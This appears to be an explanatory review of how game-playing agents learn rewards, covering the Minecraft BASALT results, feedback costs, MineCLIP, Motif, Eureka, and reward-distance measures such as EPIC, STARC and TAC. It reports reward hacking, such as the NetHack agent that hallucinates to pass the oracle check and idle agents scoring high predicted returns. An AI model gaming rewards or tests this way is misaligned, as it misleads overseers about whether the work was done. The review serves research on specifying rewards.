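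These low scores are weak evidence against reward models. The gap to the baseline was only 0.04 for KAIROS and 0.06 for KABasalt. The organisers limited each finalist to four days of training on one graphics card for all four tasks, whereas VPT's reinforcement learning had taken about 230,000 hours of play. Ten hours of feedback can provide thousands of labels if the clips last a second or two, but clips that short show little of how a house is turning out. The contest's judges watched whole attempts and answered several questions about each pair, taking about five minutes per comparison. At that rate, ten hours would cover only about 110 comparisons, or 28 per task.

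GoUp coded its agent's behaviour directly, so its win is not evidence for coded rewards either. None of the leading teams trained on a coded reward for these tasks. GoUp's result suggests that if people can describe how to do a task step by step, coding those steps may work better than learning a reward from a small amount of feedback.

### What a test of success can miss

The 2022 judges also answered questions about particular qualities, such as the waterfall's location and how human-like the player seemed. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes these answers with the 3,049 comparisons. No machine-learning agent did better than the human players on any quality. GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but it was much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. With a coded reward for placing water, GoUp would have scored close to the human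 players.

Simple measurements can still help developers monitor training. Milani and colleagues suggest counting right-clicks as a rough measure of how many blocks an agent places, because an agent that places none cannot have built a house. They warn against training on this count, which an agent could easily raise without building anything useful.

The human judgements were also limited, because judges called a draw in 28% of cave comparisons and 44% of pen and house comparisons. Many entries were about equally unsuccessful at building, so the comparisons gave little information about which was better. In 2021, about 80% of all comparisons were draws. The lower rate in 2022 may reflect better agents, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

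### Later agents on the BASALT tasks

The largest improvement since the contests came from an agent that used no reward. Ryu and colleagues tested Mirror, which uses a video model to generate frames of what an expert would do next and learns which actions produce them. For each task, they trained the video model further on the human recordings, and the agent then practised for five hours of game time. The table shows how often each method completed the task.

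| Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror, actions learned through practice | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, actions learned from recordings | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS, 2022 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloned VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |

Of the tested methods that learned their behaviour, only Mirror completed the waterfall task. The tests did not include Obsidian's 2021 agent, which had also learned to make waterfalls. The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which matches the benchmark's eleven test worlds for each task. If each agent had one attempt per world, the difference between 36% and 45% is one waterfall. Mirror's lead over the cloned agent in finding caves, nine successes against three, is more convincing.

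None of the learning methods in the comparison, including four models that follow written instructions, completed a pen or a house; only GoUp's scripts did. GoUp built a house in 91% of attempts, almost as often as people, but the contest's judges had scored its houses 1.11, compared with more than 2.2 for both human players. Mirror's results are also success rates, so they do not show whether judges would find its waterfalls as beautiful as those made by people.

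## What does each approach cost, and can AI models do the human part?

Each BASALT team could use ten hours of human feedback, while the Playhouse team collected 5.1 million marks. Besides judging play, training an agent may require recording people playing, paying for computing, or spending days adjusting a reward that seemed right in theory.

### What the studies spent

The table covers four studies that used human judgement or a program imitating it, along with VPT, which used a hand-coded reward after pretraining. Dashes mark missing figures.

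| Study | Judgements | Human time | Recorded play | Computing | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | 5,500 comparisons | About 5 hours | None | About a day on 16 CPUs and one GPU | About $36 for labour and $25 for computing |
| Ibarz and colleagues, one Atari game | Up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly synthetic | 6 to 9 hours if people made them all | 3 to 9 episodes | – | – |
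| VPT | Labels for 8,800 images, to filter the videos | About 4,500 hours of play by contractors | 70,000 hours of online video | 9 days on 720 GPUs, then 6 days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs | About $90,000 for contractors |
| Bleeding Edge | 100 comparisons, synthetic | Under 1 hour if a person made them | 9,875 hours | About a day of real-time play, after pretraining | – |
| Playhouse | 5.1 million marks | Perhaps 30,000 hours | Almost three years of play by pairs of people | – | – |

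The Atari estimate comes from a footnote in which Christiano and colleagues priced five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage and one day's use of a machine that rents for $700 a month. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little, because computing already cost about as much as the labour. At the $20 an hour that VPT's contractors earned, the labour would have cost $100. Neither figure includes the researchers' own time.

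The estimate of hours for Ibarz and colleagues is based on the pace of the 2017 labellers, who took three to five seconds per comparison. The Playhouse figure is rougher. At about 14 marks per episode, 5.1 million marks cover some 364,000 five-minute episodes. Watching them in real time would take 30,000 hours and cost about $220,000 at the minimum wage, but raters could scroll through recordings faster than that.

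VPT's costs range from $2,000 to $160,000, depending on what they include. Baker and colleagues say that 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would probably have been enough for most of their results. They used about $40,000 worth to train the network that infers key presses from video. All the recordings behind the published results cost $90,000, and the whole project cost $160,000, partly because of data lost to recording bugs and abandoned ideas.

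The nine days on 720 GPUs were for the largest model, which had half a billion parameters. The agent that made diamond pickaxes had half as many parameters and was trained for half as many passes through the videos, so its pretraining probably took about a quarter of the computing.

### When a little feedback is enough

Comparisons are a slow way to collect information. Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at a few hundred bits per person per hour, which is consistent with a rough calculation. A person who takes three to five seconds per comparison makes 720 to 1,200 an hour. Each choice between two clips carries at most one bit, or about 0.53 bits if 10% of the answers are wrong, so an hour of comparisons yields about 380 to 640 bits. At that error rate, all 5,500 labels for an Atari game would hold about 2,900 bits, the size of about 365 characters of plain text.

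Such a small amount of information can be enough if the agent doesn't need to learn much from it. In Pong, the labels mostly have to show that getting the ball past the opponent is good and missing it is bad. The agent learns how to move the paddle from its own play, which requires only computing.

Demonstrations provide more information per hour of human time than labels do. An Atari player chooses among 18 actions fifteen times a second, or 54,000 times an hour, although most of these choices are easy to predict from the one before. Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

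A reward model that covers a wide range of goals still needs many human judgements, even when the agent is pretrained. The Playhouse agent had already learned from years of human play, but it needed about 900 times as many judgements as an Atari agent. Its reward model had to recognise success at almost any request a person might make in a house full of toys, while the Bleeding Edge model only had to identify one launch pad.

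Where pretraining reduces labelling, it moves much of the cost to collecting data. The 9,875 hours of Bleeding Edge recordings came from ordinary matches, so nobody had to pay people to play. Paying contractors $20 an hour to record that much play would have cost nearly $200,000, to save a few hours of labelling for one goal. VPT's videos were also already online, and Baker and colleagues estimate that collecting a similar amount of labelled play would have cost millions of dollars. A studio whose game is not yet released has no such recordings to use.

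A team can also reuse a pretrained policy for many goals. If the recordings cost $200,000 and labelling costs $20 per goal, a single goal costs $200,020, but a thousand goals cost $220 each. Pretraining is therefore easier to justify for a studio that wants many different characters than for one that wants a single opponent.

Choosing better questions could also reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a language model and its reward model after every 64 choices, and chose which answers to compare using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the language model did as well as one trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. However, a larger model simulated the human choices, and the paper's prediction of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.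 A tenfold reduction in the Playhouse would still leave half a million marks to collect.

### The unreported cost of a coded reward

A hand-coded reward needs no labels, but it still takes human work that a comparison like the one above can miss. Even for DreamerV3, someone had to choose the milestones, connect them to the game and decide how much each was worth. Papers seldom report how long such work takes.

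In preliminary runs, Baker and colleagues gave one point for a full set of any item, whether planks or diamonds. They later raised the value of items that come late in the game. Testing a reward change like this properly means training another agent. A full reinforcement learning run took 144 hours on 56,719 CPUs, or 8.2 million CPU-hours. Even at an assumed price of one cent per CPU-hour, a single run would cost $82,000, about twice the cost of the contractor play used to train the inverse dynamics model.

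Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, give a rare round-by-round record of an expert tuning a reward. Their test, carried out at the game company Electronic Arts, used a car-racing game. The reward was a weighted sum

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f measures something about the driving, such as speed or leaving the road, and each w is a weight the expert could change. The expert received only statistics from the previous rounds, without any video. With the first set of weights, the agent never completed a lap. Over the next four rounds its success rate rose to 14%, 66%, 87% and 94%, then fell to 26% after the sixth set of weights. A person would keep the fifth version, but the drop shows how sensitive the result was to a few numbers.

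Afonso and colleagues point out that tuning may have to start again whenever designers change a track or the physics of the cars. The effort required also limits how many tasks get dense rewards. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues defined 1,581 Minecraft tasks whose success a program could check, but wrote dense rewards for only a small subset because of the effort involved.

Learned rewards also take development work that is easy to overlook. Ibarz and colleagues list at least seven ideas that did not significantly improve results, including giving the reward model the agent's actions as an input. The backflip is one of the few tasks with figures for both approaches. Writing a reward for it took two hours and comparing clips took one, but that hour does not include building the system that learned from the comparisons.

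### Using video and captions as a reward

Fan and colleagues replaced the human judge with a model trained on online videos. People who post Minecraft videos often describe what they are doing, so their speech roughly labels what is on screen. The researchers took 640,000 clips, each 16 seconds long, from 730,000 narrated videos and paired each clip with the words spoken during it. They used these pairs to train MineCLIP, a network based on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text.

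MineCLIP turns 16 frames of video into a list of numbers, v, and a piece of text into another list, t. Training compares each clip with its own caption, t⁺, and with the captions of other clips, and tries to make

P = exp(v · t⁺ / λ) / Σ exp(v · t / λ)

as large as possible. The sum runs over all the captions in the comparison, and the constant λ controls how sharply the network separates good matches from bad ones. The network learns to give similar lists to clips and captions that belong together.

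To train an agent, the researchers replace the caption with an instruction such as "shear a sheep" and compare it with unrelated instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) gives the reward as max(P − 1/N, 0), where P is the probability MineCLIP assigns to the right instruction and N is the number of instructions. With ten instructions, 1/N is 0.1, the probability of picking the right one at random. If MineCLIP gives the right instruction a probability of 0.6, the agent earns 0.5, and if it gives 0.05, the agent earns nothing.

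Fan and colleagues compared this reward with dense hand-written rewards. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for the main version of MineCLIP.

| Task | MineCLIP and a success bonus | Hand-written dense reward | Success bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
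| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 37.2 | 44.6 | 7.2 |

MineCLIP clearly helped, since the success bonus alone taught the agents little. Whether it matched the hand-written rewards is less certain. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but with eight tasks and such variable results, their test could detect only a large difference. MineCLIP did far worse on both sheep tasks. Its agents also relied on a hand-written program that detected success and gave the bonus.

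Four other tasks, such as digging a hole and laying a carpet, had no coded reward. MineCLIP provided the training reward and classified each attempt as a success or failure, giving success rates of 92% for holes and 98% for carpets. Its classifications matched people's almost perfectly on 200 recordings per task, but people had selected those recordings as clear successes and failures. The test does not show whether MineCLIP can still distinguish success from failure after an agent has trained to raise its MineCLIP score.

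Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is in view, whether the agent is near or far. This offers little guidance for hunting an animal that runs away when hit. When they trained an agent to hunt chickens with the released version of MineCLIP, the agent kept looking at the sky and never succeeded. They attribute this to videos in which the speech does not match the picture.

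The training data for CLIP4MC leaves out badly matched clips and sometimes substitutes an unrelated clip when the animal in the original looks small. The model therefore learned to give higher scores when the animal fills more of the screen, which usually means that the agent is closer.

| Target | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP with cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
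| Sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

The released model's 11.6% for cows is far below the 83.5% that Fan and colleagues reported, so differences in task settings and training evidently matter a lot. CLIP4MC's reward also has a weakness, since an agent could presumably collect it by standing next to a cow without attacking.

The model that best matched clips with captions was not the best reward either. One stage of data cleaning made the model slightly less accurate at finding the right caption, but agents trained on the resulting model generally hunted cows better. Tien and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between a reward model's accuracy and how well agents trained on it perform.

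With MineCLIP, people don't have to judge clips, but training takes more computation because a network with 150 million parameters has to process the agent's view throughout. To reduce this computation, Fan and colleagues saved the result for each frame and reused it as the 16-frame window moved forward.

### A language model's preferences in NetHack

A judge that reads text needs a game that describes events in words. The dungeon game NetHack shows a message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." *Motif* uses these messages to get preferences from Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in three stages:

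1. Llama 2 reads pairs of messages from recorded games and chooses the more promising one, or neither.
2. A small network learns a reward for each message from these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. An agent trains on that reward, either alone or together with the game's own reward.

The language model is not needed during the last stage, so the agent can play billions of steps without waiting for it. The researchers also set low rewards to zero and reduced the reward for messages that keep appearing:

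reward = r / Nᵝ

Here r is the network's output, N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and β controls how quickly the reward shrinks. With β = 1, opening a second door would earn half as much as opening the first. This gives the agent less reason to repeat one event. Such repetition led to reward pits when people judged Atari clips.

The agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon, where it met monsters it was too weak to fight. Llama 2's preferences rewarded opening doors and winning fights, which helped the agent survive longer and gain experience.

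People contributed little more than a written prompt, and changing one sentence in it changed the agent's style. A prompt that favoured gold made the agent collect 106% more of it, and one that favoured combat increased kills by 150%. A prompt to go deeper into the dungeon increased descents by only 17%.

The method still depended indirectly on the game's score. The recorded messages came from agents trained for up to a billion steps to maximise the score, so Llama 2 was comparing events from fairly competent play. The standard prompt also mentioned useful aims such as killing monsters and going down the dungeon. Without those hints the agent still did well, though its score was clearly lower.

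The most striking failure came from combining the learned reward with a coded one. In the oracle task, the agent earns 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then approached another monster without attacking until that monster looked like the oracle, and the program recorded a success.

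The loophole was in the coded test, which checked how a nearby character appeared to the agent. An agent trained only on the coded reward never found it, probably because it lacked the skill to survive for the thousands of turns required. The learned reward supplied that skill. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent instead learned to go down and look for the real oracle. Someone reading the two prompts could not have predicted this difference.

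### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as code, which people can read and edit. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of a simulator, without its reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained an agent on each and selected the best reward using a separate test of success. GPT-4 then received a summary of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search went through five rounds.

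The 29 tasks were robot simulations, such as passing objects between two mechanical hands, and none were games. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the more detailed results, Eureka did at least as well as the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks, also 83%, so the headline figure appears to include ties. When GPT-4 received only the success measure instead of the summaries, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

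Eureka needs a lot of computing to replace the expert's trial and error. One search tests 80 rewards, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, or 400 rewards per task. This was feasible because their simulator trains agents up to a thousand times faster than usual. Running 80 candidates one after another at the scale of VPT's reinforcement learning would take 480 days on the same hardware.

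The system also needs a measure of success before it starts, and that measure can be wrong, like any other coded goal. Ma and colleagues tested an alternative in which a person described in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. A large majority of 20 volunteers preferred the resulting agent to the one trained with the best automatic reward. The preferred agent ran a little slower, but its gait was steadier and looked safer.

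In the racing game, Afonso and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3, only to adjust the weights of measures that programmers had already written. It proposed new weights after receiving a written goal, the earlier weights and the resulting statistics. The first agent completed laps in 12.4% of episodes. This rose to 73.6% after one round of feedback and reached 80.4% in the last of five rounds.

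The human expert's best agent reached 93.6%, so o3 did not match a skilled person who stops revising at the right moment. But o3's first revision was much better than the expert's, and its later changes were less erratic. The comparison covers only one expert and one game. o3 also could not correct for measures that the programmers had chosen badly or left out.

In the Gran Turismo work from 2025, by contrast, a language model wrote the reward code itself, as in Eureka.

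### Models that set tasks and score attempts

In MineCLIP, Motif and Eureka, a person chooses the task. DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), an agent built on Gemini that follows instructions in 3D games, can also practise on tasks that a model chooses. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another model scores the attempt. The next version of the agent trains on the scored attempts. After initial training on human demonstrations, the agent can therefore improve in a new game without people recording more play or judging each attempt.

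DeepMind says SIMA 2 still struggles with very long tasks that require many steps and checks on whether the goal has been met. Those tasks are also likely to be the hardest to score automatically. If the scorer marks a half-finished house as complete, the next round of training will use that attempt as an example of success. People can catch such errors by checking a sample of the scores, which takes much less time than judging every attempt but still requires human judgement.

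### Goals given in writing

The Gemini 4 Argon agents that beat Minecraft in 2026 worked from a one-paragraph goal that took almost no effort to write. The larger costs were training the general-purpose model beforehand and running four agents for more than 27 hours each, or 109 agent-hours in total. A team that wants thousands of such games would have to pay to run the agents in each one. A small policy trained once on a reward is usually much cheaper to run.

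Other agents from 2026 still depend on programmers or recorded play. Tang and colleagues' controller and Sony's racing and combat agents trained on hand-coded rewards, while Mirror's goals came from recorded play.

Written instructions remove the need to turn a goal into a reward, but someone still has to check the result. The game registers the Ender Dragon's defeat, so that is easy to verify. Checking that the agents won fairly is harder, so the Gemini team assigned a fifth agent to watch for exploits.

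## What does each reward reveal about the goal being optimised?

Before releasing an agent, a studio can examine the agent's training reward, watch it play, or both. The studio mostly wants to know what the agent will pursue in untested situations, but even a hand-coded reward, whose rules are readable, shows only what was rewarded in training.

### Four meanings of "the goal"

The intended goal, the training reward and the learned goal can all differ. Human feedback adds a fourth element, which is what the people who label the play actually favour. The table shows all four separately for Montezuma's Revenge, where Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on human labels.

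| | Agent trained on the score | Agent trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Play the game well | Play the game well |
| Evaluator's judgement | Not used | Exploring is good, dying is bad |
| Training reward | Points in the game | Output of the reward model |
| Learned goal | Shows only in the agent's play | Shows only in the agent's play, which was passive |

When a reward is hand-coded, the code contains all of it and often gives some idea of the intended goal. For example, a reader of VPT's item table can see that it leads up to a diamond pickaxe. A reward model's weights aren't readable in this way, but someone who watches the labelled clips can see that the labellers marked down deaths. The labels are therefore the clearest record of the evaluator's judgement. Neither the code nor the labels show what goal the policy has learned, because that depends on the policy's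 weights.

### What comparisons leave open

A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Labels comparing two clips of equal length can't show whether the reward includes a constant at every step, because the constant adds the same amount to both clips' totals.

The constant matters when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose reaching a goal earns 10 points, takes 20 steps and ends the episode. The agent could also stall until the episode ends at step 100, or die at step 5. The table shows the undiscounted return with different constants.

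| Behaviour | No constant | +0.125 per step | +0.5 per step | −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal at step 20 | 10 | 12.5 | 20 | −10 |
| Stall for 100 steps | 0 | 12.5 | 50 | −100 |
| Die at step 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 | −5 |

Adding any constant above 0.125 per step makes stalling better than reaching the goal, and adding −1 per step makes dying quickly the best policy. All four versions fit equal-length comparisons equally well, so we cannot tell from the labels which of these behaviours the reward model favours. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that, when episodes can differ in length, the standard assumption that people compare total rewards does not guarantee a learned reward with the right optimal policies.

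The Atari experiments avoided the problem by joining all episodes into one. Another solution is to compare clips of different lengths. If a person prefers the 20-step success to the 100-step stall, the constant is probably below 0.125.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if people followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and compared clips of every possible length, their answers would determine the reward for every step that can occur in the game. The proof allows comparisons between a single step and an empty clip, so someone who preferred the step 73% of the time would reveal that it was worth 1 point. A real labeller probably couldn't answer such a question sensibly.

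The result also depends on people making mistakes at the right rates, because the size of the gap between two rewards can be inferred only from how often people misjudge which is higher. A labeller who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose each clip contains either nothing, a coin or a gem, and the labeller always prefers the gem to the coin and the coin to nothing. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 fit these answers, and so do 0, 1 and 1.5. But an agent choosing between a certain coin and a 50% chance of a gem should gamble under the first set of rewards, where the gamble is worth 5 on average, and take the coin under the second, where the gamble is worth only 0.75.

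Demonstrations leave even more of the goal undetermined. Suppose a chest contains a gem half the time and is otherwise empty. A reward of 10 for a gem and 0 for an empty chest makes opening it worth 5 on average, as does a reward of 5 for opening any chest. A good player behaves the same way under both, so recordings of that player fit both rewards equally well. In a new level where every chest is empty, an agent trained on the second reward would keep opening them. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the chances of different outcomes change in enough situations, a reward inferred from behaviour alone may be almost unconstrained in the new game. Comparisons can distinguish the two chest rewards, because a labeller sees which clips end with a gem.

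### An idle agent with a high predicted reward

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) found a related problem in a real game. They ranked twelve recordings of BeamRider, sampled 200,000 reward functions that fitted the ranking reasonably well, and used these functions to predict the returns of several agents. The best ordinary agent scored about 2,587 points in the game and had a predicted return of 57.6. An agent that did nothing scored zero but had a predicted return of 102.5.

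Brown and colleagues had noticed that agents with higher scores also tended to last longer, so they used an idle agent to test whether the learned reward function rewarded survival. The idle agent survived for 99,994 steps before the emulator stopped it, compared with about 2,965 for the best ordinary agent. It received only about 0.001 per step, against the other agent's 0.019, but its total reward was higher because it lasted so much longer. Comparing episodes of different lengths therefore helps only if some of the long episodes are bad.

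The idle agent's predicted return varied widely across the sampled rewards. At the fifth percentile, it was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best ordinary agent. A single reward model would not have shown this variation.

The researchers corrected a similar error in Breakout, where an idle agent that never released the ball had a predicted return of 41.2. They added one of its episodes, ranked below the original twelve recordings, and an episode by a strong agent, ranked above them. The idle agent's predicted return fell to −5.0, and the strong agent's rose from 98 to 607.

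### When the model learns which actions are good

If people judge each decision instead of adding up rewards, the reward model learns roughly how each action compares with the best one available. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) call this comparison the action's optimal advantage.

Suppose the player loses 1 point for every step on the small board until the piece reaches the exit. A move towards the exit has an advantage of 0. Bumping into a wall wastes one step, so its advantage is −1. A move away wastes that step and another to come back, so its advantage is −2. Someone inspecting a network that had learned these advantages would see which moves are good or bad, but not that the goal is to reach the exit. If the exit moved, the network might still favour moves towards the corner where it used to be,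 while a coded reward for reaching the exit would remain correct.

Knox and colleagues show that small errors in the learned advantages can spoil the agent's policy if the best available action's predicted advantage is not exactly zero. For example, if every move round a four-step loop has a predicted advantage of +0.1, circling for 100 steps earns 10 points, while walking to the exit in 20 steps earns at most about 2. They recommend choosing the action with the highest predicted advantage at each step instead of adding the predictions up as rewards.

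### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping does not change which behaviour is optimal. A useful measure of the distance between reward functions has to ignore such differences.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

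C = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γk

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. For any state x, m(x) is the average reward for leaving x when both the action and the next state are random, and k is the average of m over random states. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over many steps of play, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

A perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards give 1.

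EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't show in an agent's behaviour. In one three-by-three grid, two rewards produced the same best route, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. One of them included a large penalty for falling off a cliff beside the route. The penalty didn't affect the best route when every move succeeded, but if the agent could slip, the best route under that reward kept away from the edge.

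Gleave and colleagues also used synthetic labels to measure learned rewards in a maze where an agent has to get round a wall. They trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and graded the agents by the true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

| Training reward | Distance measured on random play | Distance measured on random and expert play | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
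|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Small distances from the true reward mostly coincided with good agents. The exception was Mirage, a reward the researchers designed to fool the measure. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it was higher than at the goal. Random play rarely reached that spot and expert play almost never did, so Mirage looked nearly perfect when the distance was measured on either kind of play alone, but not when it was measured on a mix of the two. A distance, like a test on held-out clips, can miss a loophole that the data rarely covers.

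EPIC's adjustment tests rewards on a wider range of steps by pairing states at random, including pairs that no move in the game connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this tests learned rewards outside their training data, where their outputs are inaccurate.

EPIC also cancels out the constant that made stalling attractive. If every reward rises by c, the adjusted reward changes by c + γc − c − γc, which is zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists such a shift among the changes that preserve the best policy. The shift does preserve it if the game never ends, as EPIC's theory assumes, but not in the example with the goal at step 20.

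*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that account for the game's rules. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order. For a game that ends, the calculation can treat the end as a zero-reward state that the agent never leaves. Adding a constant only to the steps before the end then changes the order of the policies, so STARC can detect it.

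A small STARC distance between two rewards guarantees that switching from one to the other can do only limited harm, and a large one guarantees that some switch of policy would do substantial harm. In small, randomly generated games, the correlation between distance and the loss from using the wrong reward was 0.86 for one version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are less accurate. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, where it should have been zero, and 1.71 between two opposite rewards. The method ranked five rewards sensibly, but the distances were too high.

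EPIC and STARC both compare one reward with another. If the second reward is the game's score, they measure how closely the learned reward model matches that score, which may differ from the intended goal. If the goal has no coded reward, they can only compare the model with another model.

### Comparing a reward with people's choices

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, avoids this by comparing a reward with human preferences. Muslimani and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and tested it more fully in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026). A person compares pairs of recordings, and a program checks which recording in each pair has the higher return under the reward. The coefficient is

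TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts ties in the reward alone, and Y ties in the person's judgement alone. If a reward agrees with a person on seven pairs out of ten, disagrees on two and ties on one, TAC is 5 / √90, or 0.53. Full agreement gives 1 and full disagreement −1.

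TAC works for both coded and learned rewards. It can reveal the added constant of 0.5 if the recordings differ in length, because a person would prefer reaching the goal in 20 steps to stalling for 100, while the reward with the constant would score the stall higher. If the recordings are equally long, TAC misses the constant, as the original labels do. Mirage would also get a perfect TAC if no recording went near its false goal.

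In the 2026 study, eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose the eight weights of a coded reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All could see 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preferences, and the return of each clip under their current weights. Six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small. The second group's 20% average, with a standard error of 20 points, is what would result if agents trained on one person's reward always landed on the pad and those trained on the other four never did.

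Muslimani and colleagues also turned TAC into a training loss for reward models. The loss for each pair lies between 0 and 2, so one badly mistaken label cannot dominate training as it can with the usual cross-entropy loss. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, reward models trained with this loss captured different driving styles better than those trained with cross-entropy.

### Looking inside a reward model

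Researchers can also examine what a reward model responds to. When a game has a score, the simplest way is to plot the model's reward against it. Ibarz and colleagues did this with total reward and true score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. They counted any straight line as perfect alignment, even one that missed zero because of a constant added to the reward at each step. This was reasonable because their agents played in one continuous episode.

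Reward models fitted to human labels did not match the score in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The plots alone cannot show whether the model had learned the labellers' preferences incorrectly or the labellers wanted something different from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a model that learned the labellers' dislike of deaths perfectly would still have differed from the score, because deaths do not affect the score. Ibarz and colleagues had to examine the labels as well to explain the mismatch.

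Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps to find which parts of the screen affected the reward. These maps highlight the pixels where a small change or a blur alters the network's output most. They fitted the models directly to the true reward, so labelling errors could not explain what they found.

In one small grid, the agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block and nothing otherwise. The map showed that the model mostly ignored the screen before the move and responded to the screen after it. The researchers guessed that its output depended on whether any goal block was still visible, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. When they edited the screens to test this, the output was close to 1 if the board had no goal block, as if the agent had reached it, and close to 0 if the board had two and the agent reached one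 of them.

The reward model had learned the wrong goal, yet new agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version with two goal blocks. Covering either block still raised the model's output from slightly below zero to about zero. But if the grid had contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on this model would have had an incentive to seek it out.

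In Atari, the Breakout reward model relied mostly on the ball, while the Seaquest model relied on the score display. Seaquest updates its displayed score immediately, so the model could predict reward just by detecting a change in the digits. Breakout updates its score one step late, so its model had to use the gameplay itself. When the researchers removed the score from the Seaquest screen, the model's output became much noisier, but a new agent trained on that output still averaged 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. had covered the score in their own experiments, so their models could not use this shortcut.

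Saliency maps can therefore suggest a hypothesis, but someone then has to test it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reached a similar conclusion about saliency maps of Atari agents. According to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), researchers have also learned rewards as decision trees, whose rules a person can follow, but this can reduce performance.

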